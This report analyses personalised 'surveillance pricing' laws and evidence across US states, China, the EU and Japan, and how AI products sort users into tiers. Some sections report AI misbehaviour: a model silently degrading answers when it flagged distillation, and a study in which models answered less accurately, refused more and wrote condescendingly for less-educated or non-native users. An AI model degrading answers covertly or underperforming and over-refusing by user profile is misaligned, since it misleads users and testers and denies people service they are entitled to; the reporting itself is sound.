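Retailers' main objection to the new pricing laws is that shoppers will lose discounts. Uber argued in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) that New York City's bill would hurt small restaurants with little money for marketing. Uber Eats lets restaurants offer discounts based on customers' searches and past orders. A small noodle shop might use these discounts to win back someone who has stopped ordering. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for online businesses, said the bill's definition would cover everyday personalised discounts that make groceries cheaper.

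Julie Menin, the council speaker who sponsored the bill, answered that it would not affect discounts. It does protect genuine discounts such as loyalty programmes, buy-one-get-one-free offers and reductions for students, but the New York bills seem likely to rule out at least some vouchers that an algorithm sends to individual customers because it predicts they are about to leave.

A private discount for one customer is also a higher price for another. Maryland's legislators banned private surcharges but not private discounts. New Jersey's banned both unless the shop publishes its criteria. New Jersey's approach is harder to evade, but it will also stop some offers that customers would welcome. Legislators had little evidence on how many people gain from such offers and how many pay more because of them.

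Businesses also complain about conflicting rules. The Partnership for New York City (2026), a business group, told the council that the city and state bills define permitted discounts differently, and that both the city and the state could charge a firm for the same act. It predicted that many firms would end all pricing based on customer data in New York. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports welcomes the prospect of broader changes, telling Smalley that companies that have to change their prices for New York City may do so for the whole country.

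The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has merit. An online grocer serving Baltimore, Hartford and Newark will face three definitions by August 2027, and a voucher that is lawful in one city may be unlawful in another. A single federal rule would be simpler, but Congress has not passed one, and the FTC's draft would require only disclosure. Firms can avoid the problem by offering the same published discounts everywhere.

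Retailers also say that the law already prohibits the worst abuses, and the National Retail Federation's complaint gave price gouging and discrimination as examples. But price-gouging laws generally apply to emergencies or shortages, and discrimination laws protect particular traits. Neither would apply if a shop charged Ben 40 cents more because he always buys the same brand.

Some supporters think the new laws are too weak, because customers rarely see each other's prices and few can sue. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection backed the New York City bill but asked the council to let consumers bring their own cases. Private suits would add enforcers, but customers would still need some sign that a price was personalised before suing. If New York replaces its notice with a ban, honest firms will stop personalising prices, but firms that break the ban will no longer have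 to print the notice that might have exposed them. Requiring firms to record which data went into each price, similar to China's record-keeping rule, would address this problem better than the notice did.

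## Whether personal prices harm consumers and whether disclosure helps

State legislators who ban personalised pricing assume that it costs shoppers money. European legislators, who require a notice instead, assume that shoppers can protect themselves if they know a price is personalised. Economists have tested both assumptions, but not often, and rarely on ordinary shoppers.

Two witnesses gave the US Senate Judiciary Committee different views on how personalised pricing affects consumers on 4 August 2026. Owens (2026), who directs Groundwork Collaborative, said that surveillance pricing drives up the cost of everyday necessities. Zhang (2026), who has researched and taught pricing for more than three decades, called that term misleading and argued that personalised pricing also affects who gets access to a product and how firms compete. Both views are consistent with economic theory, because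 the effect depends on the uniform price the seller would otherwise have charged and whom it would have excluded.

### When a second price helps and when it hurts

Suppose a jar of honey costs a shop $2, and Ben would pay up to $12 for it and Ana up to $5. If the shop has to charge one price, it can sell one jar at $12 and make a $10 profit, or two jars at $5 and make $6. So it charges $12, and Ana goes without. If it can charge Ben $12 and Ana $4, it makes $10 from him and $2 from her. Ben pays the same as before, Ana gets a jar for $1 less than it is worth to her, and nobody is worse off.

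Now suppose Ben would pay up to $10 and Ana up to $8. If the shop has to charge both the same price, it charges $8, because selling to both makes a profit of $12, while selling only to Ben at $10 makes $8. Ben then pays $2 less than the most he would pay. With personal prices of $10 and $8, the shop makes $14. It sells the same amount of honey, and the extra $2 comes entirely from Ben.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved in 2015 how far each effect can go when a seller faces no competition and each buyer wants one unit. *The Limits of Interval-Regulated Price Discrimination* (2024) lists their theorem's three limits, which hold however the seller sorts its customers. Buyers as a group can't end up worse off than if they bought nothing, because nobody has to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would from its best single price. Buyers and seller together can't gain more than the goods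 are worth to the buyers, minus the cost of supplying them. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (2026) explains that any division of the gains within those limits can be produced by some way of sorting the buyers.

Suppose the honey shop has 70 customers like Ben, who would pay $12, and 70 like Ana, who would pay $5, and each sale costs the shop $2. With one price, it charges $12, makes a profit of $700 and leaves buyers no gain. If it can identify each customer exactly, it charges the Bens $12 and the Anas $5 and makes $910, and buyers still gain nothing. Now suppose its data are crude and put all 70 Anas in a group with 30 of the Bens. The shop would make $300 from that group by charging $12, which only the Bens would pay, or by charging $5, which everyone would pay, so it may as well charge $5. It charges the other 40 Bens $12. Its profit is $700, the same as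 with one price, but 30 Bens save $7 each, or $210 in total.

Sorting could not help buyers as a group in the case where Ben would pay $10 and Ana $8. The shop already sells to everyone at one price, so sorting would create no new sales whose gains could be shared, and the shop will not accept less than it would earn by charging one price.

Later work has adjusted the theorem without overturning it. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris claimed that the seller never needs to charge different prices within a group. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects this but finds that almost every division of the gains is still possible with one price per group. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025), by Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, sorting can be beneficial even if it opens no new market. Matsushima warns in *Monopolistic personalized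 pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* that a firm's personal prices can do harm in a different market, so good results in the market where it uses them don't prove the practice harmless.

The theorem describes what is possible, but a profit-seeking shop would rather identify every customer exactly than have the crude data that saved 30 customers like Ben $7 each. Experiments can test how closely real firms can approach exact identification.

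### The ZipRecruiter experiments

The most informative experiments took place at ZipRecruiter, an American website that charges employers a monthly fee to match them with job seekers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) describe two that they ran with the company in 2015. In the first, 7,867 employers who reached the payment page were each randomly shown one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 cut the share who subscribed by only a quarter, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far less than it could.

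The economists then trained a model on 12 kinds of information that employers gave when they registered, such as their state, the type of job and whether they offered medical benefits. They used the model's estimates of how each employer would react to a price to calculate the most profitable single price and the most profitable price for each employer. In the table, employers' gain is the estimated value of the service to them minus what they pay, averaged over everyone who reached the payment page.

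| Pricing | Share subscribing | Monthly revenue per employer | Average gain per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95 |
| Personal prices from $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71 |
| Personal prices capped at $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93 |

Under the uncapped personal prices, 63% of employers would pay less than $327, and the median price would be $277. Yet employers' total gain would fall by 25%, because the minority with very high prices would lose more than the majority would save. The employers that gained tended to be smaller, with about 10 employees compared with 20 for those that lost. Dubé and Misra point out that personal prices can still be better for employers overall if a dollar counts for more when it goes to an employer that gets little out of the service.

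The 25% loss is less certain than the other results. About a quarter of the model's prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the estimate relies on extrapolating how employers would react to them. ZipRecruiter's managers also said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. If prices were capped at that level, employers' total gain would fall by only 2%, and revenue would still rise by 8%.

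The choice of comparison matters even more. Every personal price was above the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging, so by that measure every employer would lose. Dubé and Misra reply that the company would have discovered its market power and raised its price anyway. The company did raise its price, but to $249 rather than $327. Compared with charging everyone $249, the capped personal prices would reduce employers' total gain by 11%. People who cite the study as proof that most customers benefit from personal prices are relying on a comparison with $327, a single price that the company never adopted.

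The second experiment, in October and November, tested the predictions on 5,315 new small employers. ZipRecruiter earned an average of $22.57 per employer shown the $99 price, $37.79 per employer shown $249, and $41.59 per employer shown a personal price of up to $499. The gap between the last two could be chance, though it probably isn't (p = 0.069). About 15% of employers subscribed in each of those two groups, so personal prices did not enlarge the market overall.

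Dubé and Misra also simulated pricing with only some of the information. Employers did worse than under a single price in every version, and in several they did worse than when the model used all the information. Limits on the data a firm may use in pricing, such as a ban on sensitive data, may therefore be justified on privacy grounds but will not necessarily leave buyers with more money.

These results apply to firms buying a business service at prices based on information they knowingly supplied. They may not apply to a family buying food through an app that has tracked it for years, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on families.

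### Groceries and rides

The Instacart study recorded real grocery prices, but it probably provides little evidence about personalised pricing. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners found that, for items with more than one price, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13%. Shoppers fell into distinct groups. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all of them were in one of seven groups, and everyone in the most expensive group saw the same prices as each other on every item.

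Such groups could be customer segments or random test cohorts. Three pieces of evidence favour random cohorts. The groups had no clear link to demographics or past use of the app. Instacart said it assigned shoppers at random by product category and location. When 14 people shopped from one room in Washington, the results looked just like those of the online tests, so the shoppers' own locations were not the cause. However, the researchers could not see everything Instacart knew about its users, and the company acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

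The study's best-known figure, $1,200 a year for a household of four, is a rough calculation. It comes from applying the 7% average variation in the price of a whole basket to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. A household would pay that much extra only if it kept getting the expensive basket, but with random assignment it would sometimes get the cheap one.

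Random price tests can still lead to higher prices later. A shop that learns from a test that shoppers will pay more for crackers can raise the price for everyone. Instacart advertises on its website that its pricing software can increase a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. The legal definitions of personalised pricing don't cover a price increase that applies to everyone.

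The evidence on rides is harder to interpret. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026. On 30 routes checked online, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. On one Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 people recorded their fares within the same minute. Their fares were either about $13 or $14.99 before discounts and ranged from $2.28 to $14.99 after discounts.

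Uber denies personalising fares. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), it says that fares change within seconds, that phones side by side can report different locations, and that dozens of people checking one route can look like a surge in demand. It adds that more than 80% of the undiscounted fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median. Lyft also argued that the test might have inflated demand. Consumer Reports acknowledges that its volunteers could not observe the supply of drivers.

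Uber and Lyft have a plausible explanation for the undiscounted fares, and even the two fares in Atlanta could come from a single price update mid-minute. But both companies acknowledge using personal data to target discounts, which created most of the spread in Atlanta fares. Consumer Reports also found that 12.4% of advertised discounts only brought the fare down to roughly what other riders paid without one. Uber disputes this too, arguing that rides requested at slightly different moments are different rides.

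### Money and fairness

Chinese regulators had no field evidence on prices when they wrote the strictest general ban, and nobody appears to have published any since. Sixth Tone traces the 2026 rules to years of consumer complaints and court cases. These complaints and cases show that some loyal customers paid more, but not whether customers as a whole did. HKU Business School's *The Dark Side of Algorithms* gives an example from outside China's platforms, in which insurers charged long-standing customers higher premiums even when their risk had not increased.

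China's ban rests on fairness, for which the evidence is stronger. Surveys reported in *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) found that most consumers consider online price discrimination unacceptable and unfair and would support a ban. In an experiment in Dublin and Santiago, participants overwhelmingly called personalised pricing unfair even when it gave the customer a discount. People don't always act on the opinions they give in surveys, and many who object to personal prices probably use personal vouchers. But a legislature may reasonably ban a practice because most people find it unfair, without showing that the average shopper loses money.

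In financial terms, the evidence fits the FTC's view that the effects are mixed better than the general claim that shoppers pay more. It also gives some support to rules meant to prevent steep increases, such as Maryland's ban on higher prices, since ZipRecruiter's cap removed most of the employers' losses.

A convincing test of harm would repeat the ZipRecruiter experiment in a supermarket app or on a travel site. The firm would show some randomly chosen customers its best single price and others personal prices, and researchers would compare what each group paid, how many people went without, and what rival shops charged. Economists could also study bans by comparing grocery prices in Maryland before and after its ban begins in October 2026 with prices in a neighbouring state that has no ban. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) offers a method for cases where only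 prices and quantities from two periods are available. It calculates the range of gains or losses to buyers consistent with those figures, so an authority could tell whether buyers must have lost without knowing the most each would have paid.

### What people do with a notice

The OECD commissioned an experiment on whether a notice about personalised pricing helps consumers. *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results from representative samples of 210 adults in Dublin in October 2019 and 210 in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020. Participants first did a task that revealed personal information related to what they might be willing to pay. They then bought a series of items, some of them for real, from either of two online shops open in separate tabs. One shop charged some participants more or less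 than the other for an equivalent item.

A third of the participants repeatedly saw a notice in the shop saying that it had used their personal data to calculate the prices. Another third also read that their prices might be higher or lower than other people's. The rest saw no notice. The first notice was close to the one the EU requires and to the sentence New York requires.

Neither notice changed what people bought. When the personalised shop raised a price, participants paid on average 2% more than if they had bought the item in the other tab, and they were no better at finding the discounts. Only 6% to 38% of participants in Dublin and 4% to 15% in Santiago remembered a notice, depending on the notice and on how strictly the researchers defined remembering.

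Each version had about 70 people per city, so the researchers could have missed a small effect, and a price gap of a few per cent may not have been worth comparing shops for. But the set-up favoured the notices, which appeared repeatedly while a rival shop was one click away. A shopper at home would have to find the cheaper seller first. The OECD's full paper, *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, cautiously concludes that such notices have only limited effects on whether people spot and understand personal prices.

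A more informative notice seems to have more effect on buyers. *Consumer Responses to eXplainable AI for Personalised Dynamic Pricing Algorithms* (2025) reports five studies with 1,675 participants in all. People were less willing to buy when they were told which data had set their price than when they were told only that AI had been used to set it. The researchers attribute this to a feeling that the firm was exploiting their data. The FTC's draft would require firms to give that kind of explanation, and the result suggests that doing so would reduce their sales.

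A notice that reduces sales does not necessarily protect buyers. If Ana reads that the booking site used her purchase history to set her price and leaves in annoyance, she may give up a $140 room that costs other people $155. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *Why New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Misses the Mark* (2025) that New York's notice is likely to mislead shoppers, and the five studies give this some support. The OECD's researchers did not test a notice that tells shoppers whether their price was raised or lowered, as Connecticut's will.

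Shoppers who understand how a price responds to them can try to change it. Porat, in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, suggests that people could haggle with a pricing algorithm that learns from their purchases, for instance by turning down early offers. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, told participants that a statistical model would set a price from their answers to a survey. Many changed their answers, and this worked better when the survey's subject was closely related to the product. When it was less related, they also made worse choices about what to keep private. A notice that names the data used therefore helps only if people can work out how the data affected the price. A shopper may guess that buying expensive coffee will raise the price of coffee, but is less likely to guess whether their music or sleeping habits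 will raise or lower it.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of New York's notice. In *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* (2025), Nguyen, a former chief technologist at the FTC, found the notice at DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats and proposed tests that researchers could run. One useful test would compare orders on the same app in New York and in New Jersey, where no notice is required, before and after November 2025. Another would have a firm show different notices at random, including one with the standard price beside the personal price, and record who looked elsewhere and what they paid.

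So far, the evidence counts against the EU's assumption that a one-line notice lets consumers take the risk into account. It is more favorable to the FTC's fuller notice, mainly because firms that have to explain their personal prices may charge fewer of them.

### Detecting a personal price

Shoppers can hardly respond to personal prices that they don't notice. Dubé and Misra doubted that most employers would ever learn about ZipRecruiter's personal prices, because the site showed a price only after registration and the model used 133 variables derived from employers' answers. An employer could not have worked out which combination of answers lowered the price, and false answers would have brought it worse candidates.

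Private browsing, which the FTC suggests as a defence, may not help someone who shops through an AI agent. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) finds that, even without cookies or browsing history, an agent acting faithfully on its user's character and preferences reveals through its behaviour how much the user would pay.

Outside tests are laborious. The Instacart researchers had to discard more than half of their submissions because volunteers chose the wrong size of cereal box, picked the wrong store or left items out of their screenshots. Even a well-run test can show only that prices differ, and researchers need the firm's records to find out why. Uber complained that it could not match Consumer Reports' partial data to its own because the request times were missing. Consumer Reports could not see Uber's records, and the dispute remains unresolved.

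Regulators can demand those records, but analysing them takes work. In January 2026, China's market regulator began investigating Trip.com's treatment of hotels. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), officials inspected premises, gathered evidence from hotels and rival platforms, analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and consulted technical experts. In July the regulator imposed penalties totalling 5.2 billion yuan (about $770 million). The case didn't concern personal prices for consumers, but the same powers would work for investigating them. With access to the pricing system, an inspector could submit the same request twice, changing only the customer's profile, and see whether the price changed. That would distinguish a personal price from a surge in demand or a random test, which volunteers with screenshots haven't managed to do for Uber.

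## How AI agents already treat users in tiers

An inspector could test an AI agent the same way as a pricing system, but often would not need to, because the companies publish many of the differences in how they treat users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explain on their websites who gets which model and on what terms. By late 2026 they were sorting users by five criteria.

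| Ground | Example | Does the user pick the tier? | Does the company tell the user? | Can the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | ChatGPT's plans | Yes | Yes | Support corrects miscounted usage but won't reset limits |
| Verified status | Claude Mythos 5 | No, Anthropic admits organisations | Yes | Some programmes take applications |
| Content of the request | Safety filters on the Claude Fable models | No | Yes, since June 2026 | The user can report a mistake |
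| Age | ChatGPT for Teens | No | Yes, by email | Yes, with a selfie or identity document |
| Country | Where ChatGPT's agents are available | No | Yes, in public notices | No obvious route |

### Plans and limits

In the United States, ChatGPT has a free plan, Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20, and three Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500. OpenAI charges local prices for Go in some other markets. The plan determines which model a user gets. Since October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have chatted with GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users with GPT-6 Luna. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists the free model as GPT-5.6 Luna, so free users can't be sure which model they are using. Free users in certain countries may also see advertisements.

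The plan also determines whether a user has an agent. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced Dots for Pro and some business customers. Dots are agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to Plus, which cut the lowest price of a personal plan with a Dot from $100 to $20 a month. A Dot can watch for a price cut on a television its user has already bought and, with the user's approval, ask the shop to refund the difference. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Meta's rival agent, Muse, does some similar jobs for free, such as watching eBay listings.

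Users on more expensive plans also get faster responses. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the $500 plan includes a mode called Ultrafast, the $200 plan offers it for only one model in the company's coding tool, and the $100 plan doesn't offer it.

Subscribers choose these tiers, but the company can change what a tier includes. In August OpenAI brought back five-hour usage limits for Plus subscribers but not for Pro subscribers (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). In September it emailed subscribers to the $200 plan about a smaller allowance for work and coding. They objected, and a month later the company cancelled the cut and doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Subscribers could protest because OpenAI had announced the cut, but they would have found it much harder to notice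 an agent that quietly checked fewer websites.

### Access for approved organisations

Some models are not sold to the general public. Anthropic has strictly limited the distribution of Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026 because of the model's skill at breaking into software, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Two customers can therefore send the same request to essentially the same model and get different answers because of who they are.

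OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Rosalind, which is for life sciences research. A lab needs the company's approval to use it. In October, OpenAI offered academic labs up to 30 free business accounts for as long as a year, but only labs at US universities could apply.

### Requests that go to a weaker model

Anthropic also sorts the public's requests by content. Automated filters check every request to the Fable models for cyberattack techniques, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a less capable Opus model usually answers a blocked request. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off switching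 if they prefer blocked requests to stop.

The filters also examine what the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of the user. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent reads much that its user has never seen. If a nurse's agent opens a toxicology article while preparing a leaflet, the article could trigger a switch to the weaker model. The nurse can report the mistake, and Anthropic uses such reports to narrow the filters, but it doesn't promise to reconsider the individual request. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops before an answer begins, to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

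At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 altered its answers without telling users when its safeguards flagged possible distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their tests, and that Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. If professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, ordinary customers were unlikely to be able to.

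### Age and country

ChatGPT's age tier is the clearest inferred tier among these products. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics discussed, the times of day the account is used and how old the account is. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. Accounts judged to belong to teenagers have tighter limits on sensitive content, fewer features and no advertisements.

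Adults the system misjudges get an email and can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. Ben has far less recourse when a booking site guesses he is in a hurry, but OpenAI's process requires users to give up personal data to correct the system's mistake.

A user's country affects price, advertisements and features. The Pro version of Dots was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK until the December expansion announced in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Only US subscribers can have a Dot pay at a checkout, and they must approve each purchase.

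Governments can also impose tiers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to comply, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disputed that the flaw was serious. Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

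### Worse answers that nobody planned

A model can also treat people unequally when no one has designed tiers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models of the time (GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3) on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Before each question, the researchers added a short biography of the supposed user, varying the person's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions stayed the same, so any consistent change in the answers came from the biography.

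On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when they were given no biography. The largest drop was for people who were both. Among highly educated users, nationality made little difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians. Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users. In some cases Claude declined because the subject seemed beyond the person's experience, but answered the same question correctly for someone else.

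Adapting answers to the user, as a good teacher adapts to a pupil, can justify simpler wording but not a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors suspect that training is partly responsible. People rate a model's answers during training, and raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

The experiment has clear limits. Few people introduce themselves with a biography, every question was in English, and the researchers used a model to write most of the biographies, which may have exaggerated stereotypes. The three models are also long out of date, so the percentages can't be applied to GPT-6 Sol or Fable 5.2. The method can still be applied to them, and it suits current products better than the old ones. In 2024 the researchers worried about ChatGPT's new memory feature, which could supply the biography without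 the user typing it. Today a Dot with access to someone's inbox would have much more information about that person than the biographies gave.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

When AI agents bargain with each other, a weaker agent can cost its user money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then spent a week advertising, haggling and closing deals on the company's chat system without human help.

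Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know about the difference. They exchanged their goods based on one of the all-Opus runs.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having a Haiku agent cost the user roughly an eighth of the price. The gap was much wider in some cases. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

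Participants who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see all four sets of results when they answered, which is more than Ben would have. Some may have liked the goods that Haiku got them. But a second-hand bike has no obvious market price, so a poor deal is hard to recognize.

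Telling the agent to bargain harder did not help either, so users with a weaker model could not make up for it this way. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling or buying.

This was a small pilot in which volunteers traded with colleagues, and newer models have replaced the two it compared. Anthropic sells both models and earns more per use from the stronger one, though it published the result as a warning about inequality. A company's sales agent would probably bargain harder than a colleague's, which could widen the gap.

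### Arguments over tiers

Cost is the most obvious reason for tiers. A Dot occupies a computer even while its user is asleep, and OpenAI restored the five-hour limits on Plus to manage its computing resources. The company cited improved efficiency when it moved Dots to the cheaper plan, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). But cost does not explain every gap. Subscribers to the $100 plan can't unlock Ultrafast even if they buy credits for each use. Scarce hardware might be the reason, but the restriction looks more like ordinary versioning, which gives heavy users a reason to buy the most expensive plan.

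The safety argument for tiers is stronger, because without them there may be no public release. When Anthropic first previewed the Mythos models, it made wider access conditional on good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In a test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

These safeguards also hinder people with honest reasons. Anthropic calls its filters intentionally broad and doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. It hopes to make the filters more precise and is considering ways to give vetted researchers more access. Vetting creates another inequality, because a famous institute is easier to verify than an independent researcher or a small firm abroad.

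Supporters can also argue that tiers widen access, because a single version at a single price might shut out most people who now use the free plan. The bargaining experiment complicates this. Someone whose agent closes ten deals a month and loses $2.50 on each is $25 worse off, more than a Plus subscription costs. This is a rough illustration, since most shops don't haggle. The free agent may also still be better than none, but Anthropic's experiment can't settle that because it had no group of people bargaining for themselves.

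Critics fear that better agents will go to people who are already better off and make them richer. The rapid fall in the price of Dots and the existence of a free rival are good reasons to doubt this. But OpenAI introduced its $500 plan on the same day as Dots, so a higher tier already existed when the agent reached the cheaper one. In a price negotiation, the gap between the two agents matters more than how good either is. If Ana and the seller both upgrade, neither gains much of an advantage, but if only the seller does, Ana pays more.

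Secrecy is the hardest feature of tiers to defend. A company has some reason to hide a filter against abuse, because attackers can probe a visible one more easily. That reason doesn't justify hiding that an agent searches fewer hotels for Ben because its provider expects him to spend little. The provider could easily label each answer with the model that produced it, as Anthropic now does after a switch. Ben would then know which model he got, but not how much worse his deal was. The employees in San Francisco couldn't see that even with the results side by side.

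## Which tiered agents would be lawful in each jurisdiction

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that searches, books and buys for consumers in China, the EU, Japan and the United States. It dominates no market, and no government has designated it under a platform law. Ana and Ben both use the agent, and the company is considering six ways of treating users differently:

1. It sells a published paid plan with a stronger model and priority at busy times.
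2. It charges a returning user more for the same plan because it predicts they will pay.
3. It silently gives a weaker model to users it judges to be of low value.
4. It restricts users it scores as risky until they verify their identity.
5. It gives a different service by age, sex or country of residence.
6. It favours merchants who pay commission, but only for users on the free plan.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these designs in an AI agent, so the conclusions below are readings of the legal texts. The closest rulings concern older products, including phone plans, a video subscription and a car wash. "Lawful if disclosed" means the company may use the design only if it tells the user. "Unsettled" means the texts support two answers and no court or regulator has chosen between them.

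### A better agent for more money

All four legal systems allow the published paid plan. In China, its legality depends on Article 21 of the 2022 algorithm provisions, which bans unreasonable differences. The plan complies because Ana gets the stronger model by buying it, and Ben could buy it on the same terms. EU rules on profiling do not apply, since the company only needs to know that Ana paid. Japanese law and US federal law require the plan to match its description. California's Unruh Act, the strictest state law on unequal service, does not forbid firms from giving more to customers who pay more.

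The company could still break the law later by taking something away from people who have already paid. In 2019 the Chinese video site iQiyi began charging members extra to watch more episodes of a hit drama early, although their membership already promised early access. One member sued, and in 2020 the Beijing Internet Court held that the new terms did not bind him. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services lets a firm change a subscription only if the contract gives a valid reason. If the change harms the subscriber more than slightly, they can cancel free of charge within 30 days.

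### $20 for Ana and $26 for Ben

Ana has never subscribed, and the company offers her the standard plan for $20 a month. Ben paid $20 a month for the same plan for a year, used the agent almost every day and then cancelled. When he comes back, a model trained on the behaviour of former subscribers predicts that he will accept $26, and the company charges him that. Over a year, he would pay $72 more than Ana for the same service.

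In China this is unlawful if the price difference is unreasonable, whatever the company tells Ben. The other requirements are met: the company sells to consumers, it used an algorithm, and it based its prediction on Ben's trading habits. Price is also the only trading condition named in Article 21, in DigiChina's translation.

The antitrust guidelines for dominant platforms contain the best official list of justifications for unequal treatment, and none applies to Ben's price. Under the guidelines, Ben's purchase history does not put him in a different position from Ana. An introductory discount for a reasonable period would be acceptable, but Ana's $20 is the ordinary price, and a former subscriber with a different history would get it too. The company could argue that Ben costs more to serve because he uses the agent so much. That would justify a published rate for heavy use, but the company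 set his $26 price by estimating what he would accept, not what he costs to serve.

Disclosure could satisfy the 2024 consumer regulations and the April 2026 pricing rules, but it is no defence under Article 21 or under Article 24 of the data protection law. The February 2026 rules on platforms' rulebooks probably don't apply to this sale, because the company is selling its own plan and the State Administration for Market Regulation defines a platform operator as one that provides a place or service through which other parties trade with each other.

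In the EU the $26 price is lawful if Ben is told that it was personalized. The Consumer Rights Directive requires this notice because he is buying online, a subscription to an agent is not in an excluded sector, and an algorithm set his price from his data. A one-sentence notice would be enough.

Ben would find it hard to get more from data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an extra $6 a month for an optional service is unlikely to count as one. He can object to the profiling if he finds out about it. No EU court has ruled on such a price. The nearest official position is the 2024 agreement in which Tinder promised to tell users about personalised discounts.

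The proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on harmful personalised prices would help Ben only if the company knew he was a minor or vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well on either personalised prices or AI agents.

Japan allows the $26 price without a notice, but the company's advertising may break the law on misleading representations if its website offers the plan at "$20 a month" and Ben learns of the higher price only at the checkout. The company must also have told users, in its statement of purposes, that it analyses their usage records to set prices.

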